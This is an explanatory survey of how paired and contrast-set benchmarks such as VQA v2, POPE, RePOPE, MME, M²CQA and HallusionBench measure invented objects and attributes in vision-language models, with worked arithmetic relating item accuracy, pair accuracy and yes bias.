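# Paired visual questions as a test for invented objects and attributes in multimodal models

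## What a paired visual question is and what its score measures

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most published designs join a vision encoder to a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, then produces the answer. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that researchers often study, the converted patches go in front of the words of the question, and the language model continues the sequence one piece of a word at a time.

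When asked "Is there a clock on the wall?", the language model computes probabilities for "yes" and "no" from both the image patches and the words of the question. The design doesn't guarantee that the patches have much influence. If questions of this form mostly had the answer "yes" in training, the words alone can make "yes" the more probable answer, even if there is no clock. Researchers call this learned tendency a language prior because it comes from the training text and not from the image.

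When a model is asked whether there is a clock on a wall and answers "yes" although the wall is bare, the answer is a visual hallucination, a statement about an image that the image does not support. The model can invent an object, like the clock, or an attribute, like a wrong colour. If there is a clock, "yes" is correct, but that one answer doesn't show whether the model used the picture. A contrast pair adds a second item that differs from the first in one controlled respect, for example the same question about a similar wall without a clock. The two items are scored together to test whether the answer changes as it should.

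### Right answers without the picture

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset of free-form questions about images. It uses 204,721 photographs from MS COCO, a public collection. Online workers, instructed to stump a "smart robot", wrote three questions about each photograph, and ten other workers answered each question. A model's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.

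The workers were instructed to write questions that require the image, but many of their questions did not require it. Agrawal and colleagues trained a question-only baseline, a network given only the text of the questions, and it scored 78.20% on the yes/no questions. Adding the image raised this to 78.94%. On questions that begin with "Is there", which are the closest to the problem of invented objects, the image did not improve the score (86.50% without it, 86.37% with it). People who answered the yes/no questions without the image scored only 67.60%, so the network's score cannot come from common sense about the world. The network had learned regularities of this dataset.

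Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, point to one source of these regularities: the workers could see the photograph while they wrote the questions, and people ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" when they see a clock tower. For questions that start with "Do you see a", answering "yes" without seeing the image or reading the rest of the question scores 87%.

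The habit can also favour "no". *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) studied the yes/no questions in a companion set of clip-art scenes. On the 22 questions that begin "Are there leaves on", always answering "no" scored 98.18%. Many scenes had leafy trees, but people asked about leaves only when the leaves were missing. A program that only looked up the most common answer for each four-word opening scored 75.11% on the yes/no questions, compared with 68.67% for always answering "yes".

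Answers have to be balanced for each question separately, so that the same words have one answer for one image and a different answer for another. Goyal and colleagues explain why collecting equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall is not enough. In their data, questions starting with "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those starting with "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Groups like these can offset each other in the total while a model that sees only the question still does well on both.

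### One question, two pictures

Zhang and colleagues built such a set in clip art, which is easy to edit. They gave workers a scene with a yes/no question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped, for instance by moving the sun out from behind a cloud. They also tried a stricter score that gave credit only when a model answered correctly for both scenes. A model that uses only the question must give the same answer both times, so it scores zero.

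Scoring by pairs separated models that had similar scores on single items. Among models trained on the original, unbalanced questions, one that saw only the question scored 65.98% on single items of the balanced set, and one that also received a summary of the whole scene scored 65.89%. On pairs, they scored 0 and 3.20%. A model that focused on the objects named in the question scored 68.08% on items and 9.84% on pairs. Training this model on the balanced scenes raised its scores to 74.65% and 34.73%. The item and pair scores are not quite comparable, because partial credit inflates the item scores and the pair test left out scenes on which people disagreed.

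Photographs do not allow this kind of editing by hand, so Goyal and colleagues searched for second pictures. A program compared the internal features of an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to each original. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the second picture also had to show a woman. Ten new workers then answered the question for the second picture. The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question items. A leading model of the time, trained on the old data, scored 81.20% on the old yes/no questions and 70.40% on the new ones. Another model gave the same answer for both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%.

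The pictures are only loosely matched, since two similar photographs differ in many ways besides the one the question is about. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second picture. Sometimes the object was so small in the original that the similar photographs did not contain it. In other cases the alternative was too rare, as with "What color is the banana?", where every banana in the candidate pictures was yellow. Questions like this have a very strong language prior, so VQA v2 lacks some of the most useful pairs.

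### What can change between the two items

Later tests vary different things, and the choice decides what a correct pair can rule out.

Some paired questions keep the image fixed and change the claim. SugarCrepe, for instance, pairs one picture with two minimally different captions. A model that answers "yes" whatever the image shows, the extreme form of yes bias, fails every such pair. A model that ignores the picture can still pass, because the two claims are worded differently and one may be more plausible. *NaturalBench* (2024) quotes a question from an older benchmark, "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", which anyone can answer from general knowledge about giraffes. If its partner asked about a brown giraffe, a model would probably get both right from its language prior alone.

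Keeping the question and changing the image, as in VQA v2, prevents a model from getting both answers right from the question alone, because a question-only model gives identical answers to identical words. A smaller problem remains, since any other difference between the two images can serve as a cue. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) photographed the same objects in changed positions, and they warn that slight shifts in camera angle might reveal the answer.

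A crossed design pairs two images with two texts in all four combinations, and each text is true of only one image. Hoehing and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes a likely scene, "a person on a horse". The other caption then has to describe the unlikely reverse, "a person under a horse", so favoring the more plausible caption helps a model on one image and hurts it on the other.

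A no-image control asks the same question with the image removed or blanked, as part of HallusionBench does. Without a picture, the sensible reply to "What colour is the car?" is that there is no picture. If a model still names the right colours on many such questions, the questions can be answered without the pictures. The arithmetic that follows is for yes/no pairs with opposite correct answers, so it does not apply to this control.

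### The arithmetic of a yes/no pair

Suppose that in every pair the correct answer is "yes" for one item and "no" for the other, and that the model always replies with one of these two words. Item accuracy, a, is the share of single items it answers correctly. Pair accuracy, J, is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. Let W be the share of pairs with both answers wrong and S the share with exactly one right. A pair with both right contributes all of its items to a, and a pair with one right contributes half, so

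a = J + S/2, and therefore S = 2(a − J).

The three shares add up to one, which gives

W = 1 − J − S = J + 1 − 2a.

S is also the same-answer rate, the share of pairs with opposite correct answers to which the model gives the same answer. A model that answers "yes" to both items or "no" to both gets exactly one right. If its answers differ, it gets either both right or both wrong. Readers can calculate S from a publication's item accuracy and pair accuracy, even if the publication does not report S. The calculation does not work when a model refuses to answer, or for open questions, where a model can give two different wrong answers. For this reason, the 59.9% of identical answers in VQA v2 had to be counted directly.

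No share can be negative. J therefore cannot lie below 2a − 1 (or below zero, where 2a − 1 is negative), and it cannot lie above a. At 75% item accuracy this leaves room for anything from 50% to 75% of pairs. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right (J) | 50 | 70 |
| Exactly one right (S) | 50 | 10 |
| Both answers wrong (W) | 0 | 20 |
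| Correct items out of 200 | 150 | 150 |

Model A never reverses the two correct answers in a pair, but in half of the pairs it gives the same answer to both items. Model B gives different answers in 90 pairs, but in 20 of those it reverses the correct ones. Someone trying to repair model A would look for the reason the difference between the items doesn't affect its answer. For model B, they might first check whether the model confuses left and right, or whether the test has wrong labels.

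If the model had the same chance of being right on every item, and its errors on the two items of a pair were independent, J would equal a squared, which is 56.25% at 75% item accuracy. This is a convenient reference point but a poor test, because differences in difficulty between pairs raise J and yes bias lowers it. A model that always solves half of the pairs and guesses at random on each item in the rest also has 75% item accuracy, but its J is 62.5%. A model that gets 95% of the "yes" items and 55% of the "no" items right has the same item accuracy, but with independent errors its J would be 0.95 × 0.55, or 52.25%.

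Random guessing gets 50% of items right, 25% of pairs, and 6.25% of groups of four items that must all be right. Always answering "yes" also gets 50% of items right, but no pairs. A pair accuracy far below 25% therefore suggests that the model is giving a fixed answer rather than guessing at random.

The chance level depends on the scoring rule. Hoehing and colleagues list 0.17 as chance for a whole group of two images and two captions. That figure fits models that give each image-caption combination a similarity score, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings put both correct combinations above both wrong ones. Their chat-style models instead make four separate choices between two options, so independent guessing would get the whole group right 6.25% of the time.

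Joint scoring lowers any score that is not perfect, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without comparing it to what independent errors would produce. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups questions that people find easy into families of four related prompts. The five best models score 96% to 98% on single tries but average 85.8% when all four answers in a family must be correct. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being correct, would all be correct 88.5% of the time, so independent errors would account for most of this drop.

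### When pair accuracy is item accuracy on another scale

Signal detection theory, an older framework for yes/no decisions, describes the same answers with two other numbers. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" items to which the model answers "yes". The false-alarm rate F is the share of "no" items to which it answers "yes". When the question is about an object, a false alarm is the simplest form of visual hallucination. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how models check claims about where a photograph was taken, explains why it helps to keep the two rates separate. A model that answers "no" to everything gets every false claim right, so its overall accuracy depends on the proportion of false claims that the test's builders chose to include.

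Pairs and signal detection meet in one identity. Let Y be the share of pairs to which the model answers "yes" twice. It answers "yes" to the "yes" item in those pairs and in the pairs it gets fully right, so H = J + Y. It answers "yes" to the "no" item in those same double-yes pairs and in the reversed ones, so F = W + Y. Subtracting removes Y:

H − F = J − W = 2a − 1.

Hence J = 2a − 1 + W. When W is close to zero, pair accuracy is about 2a − 1, so an item accuracy of 50% corresponds to a pair accuracy of about 0, and 100% corresponds to 100%. A low pair accuracy then looks more alarming than the item accuracy, but both reflect the same result.

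This happens in practice. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tests LLaVA-1.5 7B on several sets of yes/no pairs and reports item accuracy ("simple accuracy"), pair accuracy ("paired accuracy") and the share of "yes" answers. In each of the three sets shown here, exactly half of the correct answers are "yes". The last three columns follow from the identities above, and all figures are percentages.

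| Test set | Item accuracy (a) | Pair accuracy (J) | "Yes" answers | 2a − 1 | Same-answer rate (S) | Both wrong (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 53.38 | 7.38 | 95.38 | 6.8 | 92.0 | 0.6 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.53 | 15.16 | 92.03 | 15.1 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| NaturalBench (yes/no part) | 60.22 | 21.55 | 85.67 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 1.1 |

The columns for J and 2a − 1 are nearly equal. Stronger models can show the same pattern. In *NaturalBench*, GPT-4o gets 81.6% of items and 64.4% of pairs right, so W is only 1.2%. The share of "yes" answers does add information. On Winoground, where the captions differ only in word order, it implies a hit rate of about 99% and a false-alarm rate of 92%. Chan and colleagues treat this yes bias as a common form of hallucination in its own right.

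When an intervention on a model raises W as well as pair accuracy, the gain in pair accuracy overstates the improvement. Chan and colleagues changed the attention weights in the last quarter of LLaVA's language model, which govern how strongly it draws on each part of its input. They shifted weight from the fixed opening of the prompt to the image and the question. On Winoground, pair accuracy rose from 7.38% to 19.50%, and item accuracy rose from 53.38% to 57.88%. By the identities, W rose from 0.6% to about 3.7%. The model did improve, because the gap between hits and false alarms widened by 9 points. Pair accuracy rose by 12 points because reversed pairs and correct pairs each gained another 3. In the extreme case, an intervention that replaced a constant "yes" with coin flips would raise pair accuracy from 0 to 25% and leave item accuracy at 50%.

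The measure d′ also separates bias from discrimination. It is the difference z(H) − z(F), where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and it assumes that the evidence behind the answers follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of item. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses d′ to score whether models can tell if two photographs show the same individual animal, because a model that always answered "yes" would get 50% without using the images.

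In the earlier invented example, model A can have a higher d′ than model B despite its lower pair accuracy. Suppose that 45 of A's 50 same-answer pairs are double "yes" and 5 are double "no". Its hit rate is then 95%, its false-alarm rate 45%, and its d′ 1.77. If B's same-answer pairs split evenly, its rates are 75% and 25%, and its d′ is 1.35. Judged by d′, A separates the two kinds of item better but says "yes" too readily, which a stricter threshold could correct. A user who has to use the answers as given can't make that correction, and will care more about A's 45% false-alarm rate.

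### What the pair still adds

The link between J and a holds only for the same balanced items, and those items exist because someone built them as pairs. On the original clip-art questions of Zhang and colleagues, the question-only model scored 78.90% and their best model with access to the scene scored 79.20%. These two scores are not enough to calculate how much the second model used the scene. Unlike balancing across a whole dataset, building pairs also lets the researcher choose which comparison the model faces, such as a clock against a bare wall, rather than rely on whatever the question-writers happened to ask.

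A pair also shows whether a model repeats "yes" or "no", so it can separate two models that have equal same-answer rates but make opposite errors. A model that answers "yes" for both walls invents a clock in the second picture, while one that answers "no" for both misses the clock in the first. Only inventing the clock counts as a hallucination in the sense used here. Sorting the double-yes pairs by object or attribute shows which ones are invented most often.

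Pairing also shows when a correct answer is weak evidence that the model matched the caption to the picture. On Winoground, LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every item for which "yes" was correct, but in about 92% of those cases it also answered "yes" to the partner item, where "yes" was wrong.

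## One image with true and false claims (POPE and M²CQA)

### Polling a model about objects

Before 2023, a common way to measure invented objects was to have a model describe a picture and count the objects it mentioned that were not there. The result depended heavily on the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that 10.5% of the objects LLaVA mentioned were invented when they asked for a "short caption", and 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description". They instead proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which the model answers "Is there a ... in the image?" for one object at a time.

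The usual version of POPE uses 500 photographs from MS COCO, whose annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph. Every photograph comes with six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions with the same "yes" questions in each:

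- Random sampling draws from all the kinds of object that are missing from the photograph.
- Popular sampling takes the missing kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- Adversarial sampling takes the missing kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, for instance a mouse when there is a laptop and a keyboard.

Popular and adversarial sampling target objects that a model might predict without using the image. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the invented objects in four models' descriptions were among the ten most common kinds in COCO. Developers had trained these models largely on instructions about COCO photographs.

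InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with random sampling, 81.4% with popular sampling and 74.4% with adversarial sampling. It recognised about 94% of the present objects each time, but its false-alarm rate, calculated from that figure and its share of "yes" answers, rose from 16% to 31% to 45%. The choice of absent objects therefore strongly affects how much a model seems to hallucinate.

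Li and colleagues also report the yes ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers "yes". Since half of the correct answers are "yes", a ratio above 50% means the model invents more objects than it misses. On the adversarial set, LLaVA's ratio was 99.1%, and two other models had ratios of 98.7% and 100%. This bias toward "yes" is hard to see in POPE's main score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and the hit rate. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 66.7%, and LLaVA scored 67.0%. A yes ratio near 50% doesn't show that a model is accurate, because random guessing also produces one.

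A model's answers in POPE seem related to what it writes freely. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. It answered "yes" for all 664 objects that it mentioned in captions. Li and colleagues checked this only for the two models with fairly balanced answers, so the result doesn't cover models like LLaVA that answered "yes" to almost everything.

### Wrong labels and changed rankings

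Newer models tend to err in the other direction, missing objects more often than they invent them. *When Images Speak Louder* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a hit rate of 77.5% and a precision of 97.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, measured against POPE's labels, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%.

Some of those misses are probably errors in the labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 photographs by consensus of two people. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had recorded a scooter as a motorcycle and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the questions labelled "no", only 1.7% had the wrong label and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because the annotators had overlooked something small, such as a person behind glass.

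If a label wrongly says that an object is present, a model that answers "yes" gets credit for inventing it, and a model that correctly answers "no" loses a point. The original labels thus favoured models that answer "yes" readily. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. These are five of them, averaged over the three ways of sampling:

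| Model | Yes ratio, original labels | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

InternVL2.5-78B rose ten places because its average number of missed objects fell from 254 to 78, while its false alarms hardly changed. With the original labels, only 4.4 points separated the first model from the last, so errors in nearly a tenth of the "yes" labels were enough to reorder the models.

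As models improve, wrong labels make up more of the remaining errors. *SpecLook* (2026), which tests a method for deciding where in an image a model should look, reports 234 POPE questions on which the system's answer after a single view was marked wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of those answers are right, and another 41 belong to questions that Neuhaus and Hein removed as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors. Correcting the labels doesn't make the test harder, though, and Neuhaus and Hein note that many models already get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right.

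Researchers still use POPE; *RelCheck* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate a way of correcting hallucinations. Comparing scores between publications is also risky because a program has to decide whether each output counts as "yes" or "no", and publications may do this differently. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes several methods, such as searching the generated text for either word, but could not verify which one any of the published baselines it surveyed had used.

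### Both answers for the same image

POPE contains true and false claims about the same photograph but scores each answer separately. In *MME*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a joint score. They wrote two questions by hand for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". Their "accuracy+" is the share of images for which the model answers both questions correctly, which is the same as pair accuracy.

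Accuracy+ showed that several models gave a fixed answer. On questions about the number of objects, mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 50% and an accuracy+ of zero, as a model that always answers "yes" would. BLIP-2 had an accuracy of 86.7% and an accuracy+ of 73.3% on whether an object exists, but only 56.7% and 16.7% on where objects are. If each of its replies was either "yes" or "no", BLIP-2 gave the same answer to both position questions for 80% of the images. Those two questions may differ only in the word that names the side.

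These results are rough because the tests of existence, number, position and colour have only 30 images each, so one image changes accuracy+ by 3.3 points. MME scores each task by adding accuracy and accuracy+, for a maximum of 200, which largely counts the same information twice. Fu and colleagues also mark an answer as wrong if it does not begin with "yes" or "no". GPT-4V scored zero on celebrities by both measures because it refused to identify people, although a refusal is not a hallucination.

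The same rule works for larger groups of questions. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turns each five-option question into five yes/no questions and gives credit only if all five answers are right. Together with similar changes to other tests, this lowers the average score for guessing from 22.47% to 2.89%.

### How M²CQA builds its statements

POPE's absent objects are often easy to rule out by looking closely at the photograph. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, published in February 2026, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues introduced M²CQA, a test whose false claims are closer to the truth. Each of its 9,990 items has one image, one true statement and two false but plausible ones. The images come from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa and show a range of subjects, including food, clothing, buildings and festivals. One shows a khanjar, a traditional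 dagger, which the false statements describe as a ceremonial sword used in dances and a hunting knife for outdoor survival.

The construction has several steps:

1. Mousi and colleagues collected openly licensed images through a search engine, with queries specific to each country.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice question for each image, with one correct option and two plausible wrong ones.
3. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered each question without the image. If both chose the correct option, Mousi and colleagues discarded the question.
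4. GPT-4.1 rewrote the three options of each remaining question as separate statements.

M²CQA presents its statements in four language varieties: English, Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written language), Egyptian Arabic and Levantine Arabic. Machine translation produced the Arabic questions, which GPT-4.1 then turned into statements. The model under test receives the image with one statement at a time and labels each statement true or false.

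In the third step, Mousi and colleagues filter out the questions that are easiest to guess by having two models answer without the image. They remove a question only if both models answer correctly, so guessable questions can remain. For example, if each model has a 60% chance of guessing the answer and their errors are independent, the question has a 64% chance of staying in.

### The counterfactual hallucination rate

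Mousi and colleagues argue that accepting a false statement means more if the model has accepted the true one for the same image. A model that rejects the true statement may simply not know what a khanjar is. They therefore define the counterfactual hallucination rate as the share of items with the true statement accepted on which the model also fails at least one false statement. If T is the share of items whose true statement the model accepts, and A is the share on which it judges all three statements correctly, then

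rate = (T − A) / T, and therefore A = T × (1 − rate).

In Modern Standard Arabic, Gemma-3-27B has a T of 0.93 and a rate of 0.30, so A is 0.93 × 0.70, or about 0.65. Of every 100 images, it judges all three statements correctly on 65, accepts the true statement but misjudges at least one false one on 28, and rejects the true statement on 7. Its F1 is 0.86, much higher than A. This F1 differs from POPE's and matches the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on true statements (0.93) and on false ones (0.81).

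Much of the contrast between 0.86 and 0.30 comes from having two false statements per image. Gemma gets 19% of the false statements wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get both right on 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, of the images, and its rate would be 0.34. The observed 0.30 is slightly lower because its errors tend to fall on the same images. With one false statement per image, the rate would be close to 0.19. Mousi and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests and found that the values changed but the comparisons between models and languages stayed the same. Rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of false statements per image.

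The other example is AIN, a model trained specifically for Arabic. On the two dialects, it accepts 97% of the true statements and has a rate of 0.79. This makes A about 0.20, so AIN judges all three statements correctly on only about 20 of every 100 images. On another 77, it accepts the true statement but misjudges at least one false one. It rejects only 38% of the false statements.

It is hard to claim that AIN understood those 77 images and was then misled, because accepting the true statement is weak evidence of recognition for a model that accepts nearly anything. A model that answers "true" to everything always accepts the true statement and has a rate of 1, while one that flips a coin has a rate of 0.75. AIN's high rate on the dialects mostly reflects a yes bias, in this case towards answering "true".

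### When a low rate comes from rejection

A model can also get a low rate by rejecting nearly everything. If it accepts only 10 of 100 true statements and no false ones, its rate is zero, though it has misjudged 90 of the images. Mousi and colleagues warn of this and advise reading the rate together with accuracy on true statements. Calculating A from the two is a simple way to do that. The table gives both for the plain true-or-false prompt. The dialect figures are averages of Egyptian and Levantine, and A is calculated from the published, rounded values.

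| Model | Rate: English | Rate: Standard Arabic | Rate: dialects | A: English | A: Standard Arabic | A: dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| AIN | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

On the dialects, Fanar-Oryx, another model trained for Arabic, has a rate less than half of Gemma's, but Gemma judges all the claims correctly for slightly more images. Fanar accepts only 71% of the true statements in dialect, compared with 94% in English, and it avoids accepting many false claims by rejecting claims in general. Fanar might still be preferable for someone who worries only about false claims, but not for a user who wants a correct account of the picture.

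### Language and model size

All four models do worse in Arabic than in English, and worse still in the dialects, on both the rate and A. The images are the same, so the drop comes from the text. AIN does well in English but drops the most, although its developers trained it for Arabic.

Some of this may come from translation, which can change a statement, rather than from a failure to understand Arabic. Arabic speakers rated the translations 4.36 to 4.66 out of 5 on average, based on samples of 100 questions per variety. But in one example prompt from Mousi and colleagues, the English statement is that a tall minaret is the most prominent feature of a mosque, and the correct answer is "false". The Levantine version states only that the mosque has a tall minaret, which could well be true, yet the correct answer is still marked "false". If this happens often, the dialect rates are too high.

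Larger models generally have lower rates. Mousi and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Qwen improved steadily with size, especially in Arabic, while Gemma improved up to the middle size and then levelled off. Training also matters, since Gemma-3-27B has about twice the rate of Qwen3-VL-32B in every language variety.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

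Mousi and colleagues also changed the order of answer and reasoning. In addition to the plain prompt, they used one that asks for the answer and then the evidence for it, and one that asks for thinking steps and then the answer. These are the results in Modern Standard Arabic, with the rate first and A, again calculated, in brackets:

| Model | Answer only | Answer, then evidence | Reasoning, then answer |
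|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.14 (0.76) | 0.11 (0.76) | 0.15 (0.73) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 (0.65) | 0.27 (0.67) | 0.23 (0.69) |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.14 (0.64) | 0.11 (0.57) | 0.34 (0.51) |
| AIN | 0.55 (0.43) | 0.35 (0.60) | 0.66 (0.24) |

Asking for evidence after the answer lowers every rate in the table, but only AIN improves much. Qwen's A stays the same and Fanar's falls, because both models accept fewer true statements. Mousi and colleagues suggest that having to justify an answer makes the model rely more on the image. But the model writes the evidence after its answer, so any change in the answer must come from the request rather than the evidence. For Qwen and Fanar, the request mainly makes them reject more statements.

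Reasoning before answering raises the rate for three of the models, sharply for Fanar and AIN. The abstract calls this increase consistent, but Gemma's rate falls, including in English and the dialects. Gemma gets its best Arabic results when it reasons first.

The increases for Fanar and AIN may have different causes. When Fanar reasons first instead of answering before giving evidence, it accepts more true statements (77%, up from 64%) but rejects fewer false ones (78%, down from 95%), so it answers "true" more often. AIN's accuracy falls on both true statements (from 92% to 71%) and false ones (from 77% to 54%), which a shift towards "true" cannot explain. Mousi and colleagues count any output that breaks the required format as wrong, so trouble with the longer format could lower both of AIN's scores even if it accepted no more false claims than before.

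The published reasoning examples don't explain why the rate rises. In one, Qwen3-VL-32B judges the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cuisine and visible in a chicken biryani. When it answers first, it correctly accepts the statement. When it reasons first, it notes that star anise is visible but rejects the statement because it considers the spice atypical of the region. This shows how reasoning can shift a model from relying on the picture to relying on general knowledge. But in this example and the two others that Mousi and colleagues discuss, the model rejects a true statement, and the rate excludes such items.

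Fanar's rate with the plain prompt is also uncertain. The main results list it as 0.14 in Standard Arabic, but the differences reported with the significance tests imply about 0.61. Fanar's accuracy on true and false statements fits 0.14 much better.

### How disputed labels affect the rate

Human annotators checked about 15% of the items. For each statement, two of them judged whether the image supports it, and a third resolved disagreements. The first two agreed on 77.5% of the statements, on average, and their disagreements often involved fine visual or cultural distinctions.

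The share of wrong labels may be lower than 22.5%, since one of two disagreeing annotators could be right and "unsure" was also a possible judgement. Qwen3-VL-32B's answers are indirect evidence for a lower figure, as they match the labels on 94% of the false statements in English. Unless the model makes the same mistakes as GPT-4.1, which wrote the statements, probably not much more than 6% of the labels on these false statements are wrong.

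Even a few wrong labels matter, because each item has two false statements and an error on either counts as a failure. If 5% of the "false" statements were actually true, and these labeling errors were independent, a model with perfect judgement would have a rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 0.10, which is Qwen's rate in English. Label errors may account for most of a rate that low, but they cannot account for most of AIN's 0.79. Comparisons across languages are more reliable than the absolute values, since the images and intended answers stay the same.

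### What the wording can give away

POPE and M²CQA change only the text, so the wording can contain clues to the answer, and POPE's sampling creates such clues. Random sampling draws absent objects evenly from all missing kinds, including rare ones, while the present objects are mostly common. A model that answers "yes" for a person and "no" for a toaster will often be right without using the image. Popular sampling reverses the clue by drawing absent objects from the few most frequent kinds, so the answer to a question about a toaster is almost certainly "yes".

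M²CQA has better protection, but its filter tests the multiple-choice questions, before GPT-4.1 writes the final statements. In the khanjar example, both false statements add a purpose ("used in traditional dances", "designed for outdoor survival") and the true one does not. If many items were like this, a model could learn to distrust the longer statement. The annotators had 99.6% agreement on whether a statement requires the image, but people are poor at noticing such patterns. On VQA's yes/no questions, for example, a network given only the question did better than people who answered without the image.

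Mousi and colleagues illustrate their rate with two pictures of lanterns, one in a Ramadan street scene and one among Christmas decorations. Both pictures are paired with the same three statements, naming Ramadan, Christmas and Diwali, but a different statement is true for each picture, much as in a crossed design. M²CQA does not require such a second picture for each item, so a model that always associates lanterns with Ramadan can judge all three statements about the first picture correctly without using the decorations.

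## Edited images and missing images (HallusionBench)

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pairs existing pictures with edited versions that change the correct answer to a question. A model that always associates lanterns with Ramadan, for example, fails when the second picture requires a different answer. The benchmark also includes some questions without a picture, to test what a model answers from memory.

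### Images and questions

Guan and colleagues started with 165 images from the internet, and human experts edited them to make another 181. The experts flipped images, reversed the order of video frames, masked parts of an image, and changed printed characters, objects or colours. For example, they enlarged one of two equal-sized orange circles and swapped two states on a map.

Every question has a yes-or-no answer. The benchmark has 1,129 items, where an item is a question combined with one image or with no image. Of these, 447 have an original image, 504 have an edited one and 178 have none. The items form 455 "control pairs", the benchmark's name for its contrast pairs. The pairs average about 2.5 items each, so many must have three or more.

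HallusionBench has two types of question. Visual-dependent questions, which make up 591 items, have no definite answer without the image, for example "Is the right orange circle the same size as the left orange circle?" Their control pairs compare an original image with an edited one. The other 538 items use visual-supplement questions, which a model may already know the answer to, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. The model gets the question first without an image and then with a chart, table, map or piece of printed text, which the experts have often edited to contradict the facts. On a map that swaps New Mexico and Texas, the correct answer becomes "yes".

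In the documentation published with the data, Guan and colleagues require the answer to follow the figure, but the questions don't always make this clear. The question about New Mexico adds "on the map" when there is a map. Another question asks whether China has the largest population in the world, followed by India and then the USA, and its wording stays the same when it is shown with an edited chart that puts the UK first. The expected answer is then "no", although the question is about the world and not the chart. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023, answered "yes, according to the chart", which is false under either reading because the chart puts the UK first.

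That item is also out of date, because India overtook China in 2023. A newer model that knows this could answer "no" both times. It would be marked wrong without the chart, where the expected answer is "yes", and right with the chart, even if it never read the chart.

Adding "on the map" creates a smaller problem, because the two items then differ in wording as well as in the image. The wording differs more in one pair, where the question without an image is whether "We shall fight on the beaches" was made in the UK, and the question with an image is whether "the text in this figure" was made there.

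### Three accuracy scores

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". They gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. An answer graded "unclear" counts as correct if there was no image and as wrong if there was one. A model can therefore get all 178 no-image items right by replying that it cannot tell.

Let b(I, q) be 1 if the model's answer to question q about image I counts as correct, and 0 otherwise. The three scores are

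aAcc = (sum of b over all items) / (number of items)

fAcc = (number of images with b = 1 for every question) / (number of images)

qAcc = (number of questions with b = 1 for every image) / (number of questions)

The first, "all accuracy", is item accuracy. "Figure accuracy", fAcc, requires correct answers to all the questions about one image, as the joint score in MME does. "Question pair accuracy", qAcc, is the same as pair accuracy when a question has two items, but it also covers larger groups. *Revisit What You See* (2025), which uses HallusionBench to test a method for generating answers, also defines qAcc as a correct answer for all of a figure's image variants.

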